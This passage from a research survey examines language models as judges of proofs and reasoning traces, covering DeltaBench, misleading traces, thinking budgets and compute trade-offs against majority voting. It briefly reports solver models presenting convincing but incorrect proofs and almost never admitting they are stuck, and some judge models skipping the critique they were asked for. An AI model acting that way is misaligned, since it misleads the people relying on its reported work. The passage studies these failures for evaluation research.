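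Researchers already use repeated judging when a wrong verdict would contaminate training data. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) kept a model's solution as a training example only if several judgments all accepted it, because they considered a single judgment from a strong model too unreliable. To grade the trained models' proofs, they combined three judges, one of which graded each proof repeatedly. The combined grades had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades on 90 individual proofs. That is lower than ProofAutoGrader's 0.93 to 0.96, but it may well be more impressive, because the scores were not averaged over problems, which would have smoothed out errors.

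### Research-level proofs

All of these tests use competition problems, which already have solutions. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 77 research-level problems from mathematicians, 23 of them open when submitted. A program checks the answers to short follow-up questions, but the mathematician who wrote each problem grades the main proof by hand, from 0 to 3. When other mathematicians regraded a small sample, they agreed with the original grade about 90% of the time.

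GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of these problems. Like the USAMO solvers, the models almost never reported being stuck and instead produced convincing but incorrect proofs. A judge of such proofs can't rely on the solver's confidence, and open questions have no reference solution to compare against.

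## Is a long reasoning trace harder to check than a final answer?

Mathematicians write proofs for other people to read. A reasoning trace has no such reader, and it can run to thousands of words of guesses, dead ends and corrections. A judge of a reasoning model's work might receive any of three things:

- the final answer alone, in which case a judge without a reference solution has to solve the problem itself or go by what looks plausible;
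- the tidy solution that the model writes after it has finished thinking, which is what judges read in Hard2Verify and the collections of proofs;
- the raw trace, including everything that the tidy solution leaves out.

The raw trace contains the most evidence, but people find it hard to follow. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, showed nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace with errors. Four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions because the reasoning branched or backtracked. Judges trained on tidy solutions may have similar trouble. According to *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), existing process reward models are better suited to final responses than to the thinking that comes before them.

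### When the model corrects its own error

Here is an invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 50 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5:

1. There are 16 multiples of 3 and 10 multiples of 5.
2. So 16 + 10 = 26 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5.
3. That leaves 50 − 26 = 24.
4. Wait, I counted 15, 30 and 45 twice. It should be 26 − 3 = 23.
5. So the answer is 50 − 23 = 27.

The final answer is right, and a tidy solution would contain no errors. In the trace, step 2 is wrong, step 3 subtracts correctly from a wrong number, and step 4 corrects the mistake. On a benchmark for finding the first error, the expected response would presumably be "step 2", but "no error" would also be a reasonable reply because the final answer isn't affected.

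Researchers who train process reward models have to settle this somehow, and they have settled it differently:

- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels everything up to a given step instead of the step by itself. After one error, every later label is "wrong", so steps 2 to 5 all fail, including the correction and the right answer.
- *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) marks a step incorrect if later text repaired a flaw in it. Step 2 fails even though the trace recovers.
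- *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels both the spread of an error and the point where it stops. Steps 2 and 3 would fail, and steps 4 and 5 would pass.

The last of these describes the invented trace best, but it requires a labeller that can tell a real correction from a "wait" that corrects nothing. The paper uses language models as labellers and acknowledges that their ability limits the accuracy of the labels.

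The best rule probably depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know only about uncorrected errors. Someone training a model may want to discourage step 2 and encourage step 4, which isn't possible with a rule that marks both steps as wrong.

### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, February 2025) introduced DeltaBench, the main test of judges on raw traces. It contains 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are for mathematics problems, 373 for programming, 154 for physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 for general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and the longest has 13,246.

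The researchers first used programs and language models to check final answers, then sent human annotators the traces that had probably gone wrong. Labelling every step would have been very slow, so they split each trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. Each trace has 16 sections on average.

Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects recorded four things about each section:

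- whether it tried a new strategy;
- whether it helped towards the right answer;
- whether it contained an error and, if so, the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction;
- whether it re-examined earlier work, and whether that re-examination was correct.

Three people labelled each trace, two more reviewed the labels, and a further five made spot checks.

A judge has to identify every wrong section in a trace, not just the first. Its score on each trace is F1, which combines recall (the share of wrong sections it flagged) with precision (the share of sections it flagged that were wrong). The benchmark averages this score over all traces. The table gives results for 12 of the 23 judges.

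| Judge | Kind | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 32.3 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
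| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 30.1 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 17.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B | Process reward model | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

All of these scores are low, and the reasoning models have no advantage. On ProcessBench, o1-mini easily beat GPT-4o, and the distilled Qwen model easily beat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but here both results are reversed. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, score about the same. R1 also did poorly on a separate count, naming at least one genuine error in only 41% of the traces, compared with 69% for GPT-4 Turbo.

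But some of the reasoning models weren't really doing the task. When He and colleagues examined the failures, they found that the distilled R1 models tended to answer the original question instead of criticising the trace. o1-preview often assumed that a trace was correct without examining it properly, which hurt its results because the benchmark consists of traces that went wrong. GPT-4o never ignored the instructions in this way. So DeltaBench shows that early reasoning models criticised long traces poorly when simply asked to. It is weaker evidence that they would still have missed the errors with a better prompt or some training in following such instructions.

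The ranking of the process reward models is also uncertain, because it depends on the cutoff below which a section counts as wrong. He et al. used one standard deviation below the average score. With a different cutoff, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 46.5, higher than any of the prompted critics, but He et al. consider this an overestimate because that cutoff forces the model to flag a fixed share of sections. Another measure needs no cutoff because it uses only the section the model scored lowest. That section was wrong in 49% of the traces.

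### Longer traces and the judge's own traces

The critics did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models stayed roughly level, which He and colleagues put down to their reading one section at a time, while a critic takes in the whole trace at once. Longer traces probably come from harder problems, and that could explain some of the critics' decline. It should have hurt the process reward models too, though, so length itself does seem to matter. (They also had less to lose, since their scores were lower to begin with.)

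Most judges were best at spotting miscalculations and worst at spotting a badly chosen strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on miscalculations and 23% on strategy errors.

QwQ, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and R1 all scored lower when judging their own traces than when judging those of the other models, and R1's score was 36% lower. The researchers conclude that these models are weak at self-criticism. But R1's traces may be hard for any judge, because only 3.1% of the errors in them were miscalculations, which are relatively easy to catch. That explanation doesn't work for QwQ, which did worse on its own traces even though 17.9% of the errors in them were miscalculations.

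### Does it help to show the judge the reasoning?

In DeltaBench, judges look for errors in a trace. Often, though, a judge only needs to decide whether the answer is right, and the trace is just possible evidence. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this case by giving ten judges the same answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. They used 500 questions from each of two factual-knowledge sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH500.

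The judge had to reply with one word, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection. The researchers classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges because of their size and own scores on factual questions, and the rest as weak.

The paper mostly reports raw agreement and shares of all answers. The next table shows its figures for Natural Questions converted to TPR, TNR and balanced accuracy. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% of them were correct. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

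| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 / 96 | 50 / 14 | 67 / 55 | 58 / 33 |
| GLM-4-32B | 97 / 99 | 39 / 17 | 68 / 58 | 52 / 36 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75 / 85 | 81 / 43 | 78 / 64 | 79 / 53 |
| GPT-4o | 89 / 83 | 70 / 71 | 79 / 77 | 74 / 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 / 75 | 55 / 77 | 73 / 76 | 63 / 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 / 56 | 71 / 92 | 81 / 74 | 76 / 84 |

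The reasoning misled the weak judges. Qwen3-8B rejected half of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, but only one in seven when it also read the reasoning. GLM-4-Z1-32B, a reasoning model built on GLM-4-32B, judged better than Qwen3-8B in both conditions, but reading the reasoning hurt its judging at least as much.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges read more selectively and can sometimes use the reasoning to judge better. The converted figures support this only weakly. Claude's raw agreement rose by eight points when it saw the reasoning, mostly because it became stricter on a set where three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Of the 116 correct answers, it accepted 105 without the reasoning and only 65 with it, and its balanced accuracy fell. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only judge in the table whose balanced accuracy improved, and it gained less than three points.

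The mathematics results have the opposite distortion. On GSM8K, 94% of the answers were correct, and Qwen3-8B accepted 99% of them when it saw the reasoning. Its agreement as a judge rose from 75% to 95%, but a judge could score that well by accepting nearly everything. On a subset of MATH500 with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement from 68% to 58% and GPT-4o's from 96% to 90%, and barely changed Claude's. Of the six judges tested on this subset, only Llama 3.1 8B did better with the reasoning.

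Strong judges were also easy to mislead when the reasoning came from a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% of its answers to Natural Questions right. When the judges saw only the answers, GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong ones and Claude accepted 12%. When they also saw the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 87% and Claude 63%. Whether a trace misleads a judge may therefore depend more on how convincing the trace is than on how capable the judge is.

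### What the judges were reacting to

To find out what in the reasoning swayed the judges, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of each trace, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. Since 45% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek-V3.1 was rejecting nearly all the correct ones. The statements had less effect at the end of the trace, where GPT-4o still accepted 39% of the answers.

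Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, but GPT-4o accepted 23% of the answers when all of the planned falsehoods were included, more than when the statements were true. These judges seem to have responded at least as much to the text's coherence as to its truth.

Two of the paper's examples show why a trace can still be worth reading. Qwen3-8B said Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. In its trace, the model noted that some sources give 1957 for the first import, then dismissed them, which a judge shown only "1958" could not have seen. In the other example, Qwen3-8B had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". It first placed the song on the wrong album, then built a coherent story around the wrong person, and weak judges accepted it.

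A judge that sees only the final answer can't be swayed by a reasoning trace, but it has to know or work out the answer itself. Tu and colleagues required an immediate verdict, so their judges had no chance to work it out. This restriction matters little for obscure facts, which a model can't derive if it never learned them, but it matters a great deal for school mathematics, where a reasoning model could solve the problem and compare answers. Their results therefore show how a trace affects a quick verdict, and may exaggerate the harm to a judge that thinks first.

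They also raise a more basic objection to using the trace. A trace can contain a real flaw and still end in a correct answer, so a judge that rejects the answer because of the flaw may be wrong. A model that can't tell whether an answer is right is also unlikely to judge the reasoning behind it reliably, because it would have to check many intermediate steps as well.

### Newer tests of errors in traces

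In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided ambiguous labels by planting the errors themselves. They had GPT-5.4 remove traces that already contained errors, then rewrite parts of the remaining traces to introduce specific kinds of failure. After reviewing the results by hand, they kept 130 traces, which they call LensBench. Five models then searched for the errors using a system that reads a trace piece by piece, keeps a compressed memory of it and can call external tools.

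Overall F1 scores on LensBench ranged from 66.3 for Qwen3-32B to 82.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tests are too different to compare these scores with DeltaBench's much lower ones. The models were again weak at finding logical errors, which the averages obscure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 98.5 on unsafe content and 87.0 on needless repetition, both of which LensBench counts as errors, but 60.3 on logical errors. It found fewer than half of the logical errors, and Qwen3-32B found about a quarter.

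Even dividing a trace into steps is awkward. Wang and colleagues note that the usual method, cutting at every blank line, can split code or a derivation in two. A language model asked to divide the trace may do it differently each time, or alter the text. Wang and colleagues instead cut at a blank line only if the line before it ends a sentence.

### Scoring recovery instead of errors

If a model can correct itself, perhaps evaluations should measure whether it does. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an arithmetic slip, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and compares both its later reasoning and its final answer with the truth. This simple method requires no step labels. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) extends the idea to seven kinds of interference, including a wrong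 step, a paraphrase and the opening of an unrelated trace. As with repairs after a critique, a correct final answer may only mean that the model solved the problem again.

Another approach makes corrections explicit. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), each step is an ordinary step, a statement that the previous step was wrong, or a corrected version of the wrong step. In the invented trace, this format would separate "I counted 15, 30 and 45 twice" from the new calculation, so a judge could score the two separately. The format of a trace seems to affect how well models can correct it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gave models only problems they had got wrong, and found that the models corrected more answers when their reasoning consisted of separate, complete thoughts than when it was one continuous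 text.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a judge's comments on a trace help the model that wrote it. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super made 1,920 attempts at the 2026 AIME problems, and a panel of judges found significant faults in 877 of them. When the model retried those problems and was told only which steps were faulty, it solved 71.2%. When it was also told what each fault was and how serious, it solved 76.2%.

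Comparing several traces may be easier than finding the error in one. *ExComm* (2026) examined four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite working on the same problem in parallel. On AIME problems, 71.5% of the errors in their reasoning contradicted another copy's reasoning at the same stage, as did 67.0% on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. A separate module looked for such contradictions, used tools to settle them and sent the results only to the copies involved. The average score across both sets of tasks rose to 46.2%, compared with 40.5% for the best alternative method, but part of the gain came from a second module that steered the copies towards different strategies. The count of contradictions also depends on the accuracy of the three language models that identified the errors, which may have missed mistakes that all four copies made.

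## Does a larger thinking budget improve judging as much as solving?

A model's thinking budget is either a limit on the reasoning tokens it can use before answering or an effort setting, such as "low" or "high", that controls the amount less directly. Raising the effort made several judges better at checking olympiad solutions on Hard2Verify. Few researchers have varied the budget for both judging and solving in the same model, so it is harder to establish whether judging gains as much.

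### How solving changes with the budget

As the thinking budget grows, solving accuracy usually rises fast at first and then levels off. The table shows this for two models. Skywork-R1V3 is a reasoning model that reads images as well as text. Its developers tested it on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures (*Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, 2025). The other two columns come from *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems and the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond.

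| Budget (tokens) | Skywork-R1V3, MMMU (%) | DeepSeek-R1 32B, AIME (%) | DeepSeek-R1 32B, GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 68.9 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 61.6 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 67.7 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| 4,000 | 72.3 | 46.5 | 48.2 |
| 8,000 | 75.2 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| 12,000 | – | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| 16,000 | 76.0 | 54.9 | 53.1 |

Raising the thinking budget from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points on AIME, while raising it from 8,000 to 12,000 added only 2. Accuracy levels off sooner on easy problems. Zhou and colleagues sorted competition problems by difficulty and found that the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A very small budget can be worse than none: Skywork-R1V3 lost 7 points when it had 1,000 tokens to think, presumably because it had to answer before it had finished reasoning.

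The decline at the end of the AIME column is weak evidence that too much thinking lowers accuracy, since 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. The drop on GPQA Diamond, from a peak of 55.6% at 10,000 tokens, is about five questions. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often an answer flipped from right to wrong, but the published counts can't be correct, because they imply a net loss of 55 right answers between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens on a set of 60 problems where accuracy barely changed.

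Larger declines occur with some models. *CaveBench* (2026) compares low and high effort on 200 questions about physical apparatus. From low to high effort, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol also got worse on some kinds of apparatus, but each kind had only ten questions, so these differences are unreliable.

### A larger budget and a longer trace

Some of the evidence that more thinking can hurt comes from forcing models to keep going. Zhou and colleagues added the word "Wait" to the model's trace when it tried to finish early, so with a budget of 16,000 tokens it had to write 16,000 tokens, even on an easy problem. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one case accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100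 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000.

They explain the rise and fall with a simple model. Suppose the answers form a bell curve with variance σ², and the reward is another bell curve with variance *r*², centred a distance *d* away. The average reward is then

exp(−*d*² / 2(*r*² + σ²)) / √(2π(*r*² + σ²))

If *d* is large enough, this rises as the answers spread out, because more of them land near the right one by luck. It peaks when *r*² + σ² = *d*² and then falls. If the answers are already centred on the right one, spreading them out only lowers it. Ghosal and colleagues found that adding "Wait" did make a model's answers more varied, and they call the early gains an illusion. That seems too strong as a general account of thinking budgets, because a model may also gain from having room to finish a derivation.

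Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured that benefit more directly by raising the token limit without forcing the model to use it. Qwen3.5-9B attempted 1,276 hard problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens and reached it on 213 of them. When Lorup let those traces continue up to 80,000 tokens, the model solved a net 32 more problems. The other 1,063 traces had already ended, so the larger budget could not affect them.

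When a model chooses how long to think, the length depends on the problem. In Lorup's tests, the same model used an average of 26,900 tokens on recent competition problems and got 68.1% right, but used 11,800 on an older set and got 98.2% right. Harder problems can lead to both longer thinking and more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra 15,000 tokens caused the errors. People also take longer on harder problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B used more tokens on the questions that people took longer to answer, even after adjusting for question length.

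Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 54.2% for traces that naturally ran to between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens to 47.3% for those between 12,000 and 16,000. They took this as confirmation that overthinking occurs even when models aren't forced to think longer. But the same pattern would appear if longer thinking did no harm, because harder problems tend to produce both longer traces and more errors. Changing the effort setting and comparing traces at one setting can also give different results. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the model listed more references that could be verified when effort was set higher, but at a given setting, stronger visible reasoning did not consistently go with better references.

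Much of a long trace may still be unnecessary. Lorup interrupted Qwen3.5-9B's traces every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer. On the hard problems, 54% of its thinking came after its answer had stopped changing. Those tokens are hard to save because it is only clear afterwards that the answer had stopped changing. Stopping the model once three forced answers in a row agreed lowered its accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 points, depending on the set of problems. Some of this late thinking is probably the model checking its work, which looks wasted unless the answer was wrong.

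### More computation for the same judge

Kim and colleagues tested two ways of giving judges more computation on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a solution. In the first, the judge reads the solution eight times and the majority verdict becomes its answer. In the second, it judges one step at a time, seeing the problem and the earlier steps, and its answer is the first step it rejects. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so the two methods use a similar number of model calls. Combining them takes about 60 calls per solution. The table gives average F1 over the four sets of problems.

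| Judge | Kind | One reading | Eight readings | Each step separately | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 14.8 | – | 22.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 45.0 | – | 60.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
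| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that judging improves steadily as the judge generates more reasoning tokens. Their averages support this, but results on individual test sets sometimes don't. On GSM8K, the easiest set, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.9 with one reading, 82.2 with eight, and 80.3 when it judged each step separately. It beat its single-reading score only when it combined both methods, reaching 86.6. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 88.0 with eight readings but 86.8 with both methods, which used several times as much computation.

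Checking in separate steps may do worse on easy problems because each step is another chance for a false alarm, and small error rates add up, as they do in checking plans. Voting can cancel some of these false alarms, which could explain why combining it with separate steps recovers the lost performance.

Judging steps separately added 15.0 points for the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but only 3.1 for the distilled reasoning model of the same size. The chat model had more room to improve, which explains part of the difference, but it also closed 27% of its distance to a perfect score, compared with 13% for the reasoning model. This is probably because judging steps separately makes a chat model examine each line, which the reasoning model already does to some extent in a single long reading. QwQ-32B-Preview gained even more, 24.4 points, but it started far below the other two reasoning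 models of its size. With both methods, all three reasoning models scored within a point of each other, at 82 to 83.

These experiments add more readings rather than making each one longer, so they have no direct counterpart in the solving curves above and are more fairly compared with several complete attempts at a problem. On Lorup's development set, Qwen3.5-9B solved 86.5% of problems with one attempt and 88.3% with the majority answer from four, which removed about 13% of its errors. Using eight readings instead of one closed about 9% of the gap between the distilled 32-billion-parameter judge's score and a perfect score. The models and tasks are too different to rank the two gains, but neither is large.

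### Turning up a judge's effort

Changing the effort setting is closer to letting a judge think for longer, and the results depend heavily on the model. Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 olympiad proofs at its default setting and at high effort. At high effort, the model used about four times as many reasoning tokens and cost four times as much, but it agreed with the human verdicts on 84.0% of proofs at both settings. Ten verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse. For gpt-oss-120B, agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

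The two results may come from different parts of one curve. Gemini was already using about 2,400 tokens per proof at its default setting, while gpt-oss-120B started with almost no thinking. Other large gains also come from models that started with little or no thinking. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a 10.5-point gain from switching on the thinking mode of a small Qwen3 judge, although *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that such gains depend on the kind of task.

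A judge without a thinking budget may also be unable to follow its instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a judge that looks for omissions in clinical notes written by AI. Using the same detailed prompt, which an automatic search had produced, the judge scored 0.546 with no reasoning effort and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 0.669 with high effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have blamed the prompt.

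### Judging agents that use a computer

*OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed effort curves for judges. It is a benchmark of 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task has about nine subgoals, and people labelled every step of an agent's work. The judge receives the whole record, sometimes hundreds of screenshots, and makes up to four decisions about each step: which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress, and whether it completes the subgoal.

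The judges were three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, listed from most to least expensive. The next table shows Sol's results. The middle columns are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The last column is the share of subgoals whose final status Sol got right.

| Effort | Output tokens per task | Subgoal aimed at | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Final status right (%) |
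|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.8 |
| Low | 2,706 | 95.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 96.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| High | 4,900 | 97.0 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Extra high | 7,072 | 97.2 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Maximum | 12,004 | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| Second human | – | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6 |

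Sol's judgments of completion improved by 26.5 points, and nearly all of that gain came by medium effort. After that, more than tripling the output raised the share of final statuses it got right by only 1.2 points. The solving curves have the same shape. The cheaper models improved less regularly. Terra's average over the four decisions was 77.2 with no reasoning, fell to 75.6 at low effort and exceeded 77.2 only at extra high effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small thinking budget may cut explicit thinking short, which would fit Skywork-R1V3's poor score with 1,000 tokens.

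The exception is judging whether a subgoal is feasible. A subgoal is infeasible if, for instance, it requires a menu option that doesn't exist. Between no reasoning and maximum effort, Sol's score fell from 67.5 to 61.9 and Terra's from 65.2 to 62.0. People marked 15.3% of cases infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort, perhaps because its longer reasoning turned up more ways the subgoal might still be possible, much as gpt-oss-120B filled gaps in some of the proofs it judged. The scoring may account for a little of the decline in Sol's score, because feasibility counts only for steps where the judge has picked the right subgoal, and those steps change with effort.

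Sol wrote almost six times as much at maximum effort as with no reasoning, but the total cost rose by only 32%, from $189 to $250, because most of the money went on reading the screenshots. Longer thinking therefore adds relatively little to the cost of a judge that reads a lot and writes little, whereas Gemini's bill for short proofs rose almost in line with its thinking. Wang and colleagues ran each agent at only one effort setting, so their results don't show whether the same increases in effort would have helped the models do the tasks.

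### The same model on both tasks

The closest comparison of solving and judging is in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 at two thinking settings, "high" and "xhigh" (extra high). At each setting, the model wrote university-level proofs and judged other models' proofs against human standards of validity.

 Experts had already marked the proofs it judged. The scores that count reasons also require the judge's explanation to match the expert's.

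| Task | High | Extra high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs, 200 undergraduate problems (% accepted) | 53.3 | 64.5 | +11.2 |
| Writing proofs, 45 doctoral problems (% accepted) | 46.1 | 48.9 | +2.8 |
| Judging 888 proofs, verdict only (balanced F1) | 76.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Judging 888 proofs, verdict and reasons (balanced F1) | 63.6 | 64.9 | +1.3 |
| Writing proofs, 31 doctoral problems used for both tasks (% accepted) | 59.7 | 62.1 | +2.4 |
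| Judging 91 proofs of those 31 problems, verdict and reasons (balanced F1) | 55.9 | 58.0 | +2.1 |

On the undergraduate problems, the extra effort clearly helped GPT-5.5 write proofs but didn't help it decide which proofs were valid. The share of valid proofs it accepted rose by half a percentage point, and the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell by half a percentage point. The reasons it gave for its verdicts improved slightly.

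The doctoral problems don't show the same contrast. A gain of 2.8 points on 45 problems is little more than one problem, and on the 31 problems used for both tasks, writing and judging improved by about the same amount. Those 31 problems are the fairest comparison because the mathematics is the same, but they are too few to show a difference of a few points. The evidence that effort helps solving more than judging therefore comes from the undergraduate problems.

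The comparison also rests on one model at two settings near the top of its range. If GPT-5.5's judging had already levelled off by "high", as Sol's nearly had, the comparison would miss any gains at lower settings. A test that began with no reasoning might find a large improvement in judging too.

The measured gain may also be inaccurate because a trained model graded GPT-5.5's proofs. In a test on 94 other proofs, this grader accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and 15.0% of the invalid ones. If those rates applied here, each 1-point rise in the percentage of valid proofs would raise the accepted percentage by only 0.644 points. A measured rise of 11.2 points would then correspond to a true rise of about 17, with random grading errors hiding the rest. But if extra thinking also made GPT-5.5's flawed proofs more convincing, the grader would accept more of them, and part of the measured gain would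 be false. Human grades for the two settings could settle this, but Kong and colleagues don't report them.

Factual questions give a different result. In *The Future of Facts*, the largest GPT-5.4 model answered such questions and judged answers to them at low and medium effort. It answered 45% correctly at both levels. Its balanced accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to about 75%, because it accepted 90% of correct answers instead of 82%, though it rejected only 61% of wrong ones instead of 64%. Thinking can't supply a missing fact, but it may turn up something that makes a proposed answer look right, whether or not it is. The two smaller GPT-5.4 models also accepted answers more readily at medium effort, and rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones. The extra effort changed little for the Gemini 3 models, except that the smallest accepted fewer correct answers.

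## Is computation better spent on judging or on more attempts?

Extra computation often makes a judge more accurate, but it could instead be used to generate more attempts at the problem. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can sample many solutions and take the most common final answer (majority voting), or sample fewer and have a judge choose among them. Majority voting is a strong alternative to judging because counting answers takes almost no computation.

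### The price of a judgment

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, write the cost of *S* solutions with *V* judgments each as

*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

One unit is the computation needed to write one solution, and λ is the length of a written judgment divided by the length of a solution. Majority voting over *S* solutions takes *S* units because it needs no judgments.

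In the main experiments, λ is 2, meaning that each judgment takes twice as much computation as a solution, because a judge that goes through a solution step by step tends to write more than the solver did. Generating 8 solutions and judging each four times therefore takes as much computation as generating 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 solutions without judging them. With 32 judgments per solution, it takes as much as generating 520.

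The formula applies when one model does both jobs. If the judge is larger or smaller than the solver, λ must also include the ratio of the judge's size to the solver's, since a larger model needs more computation per token. Kim and colleagues give the example of a 70-billion-parameter solver that writes 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter judge that writes 3,000. Each judgment then takes 3 × 7/70 = 0.3 times as much computation as a solution. If the two models swapped roles and the judge still wrote 3,000 tokens and the solver 1,000, each judgment would take 30 times as much computation as a solution.

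### Judging against majority voting

Singhi and colleagues ran most of their tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on 128 problems from MATH. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on judgments by GPT-4o, had the copy judge each solution up to 32 times, and chose the solution with the best average. With 32 judgments per solution, this method matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But including the judgments, it needed 8 times as much computation as voting to reach the same score.

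The table gives their results for other models and problems. The last two columns show the largest gain they report over voting and how much more computation it took.

| Solver and judge | Trained to judge? | Problems | Computation needed to match voting | Gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
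| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
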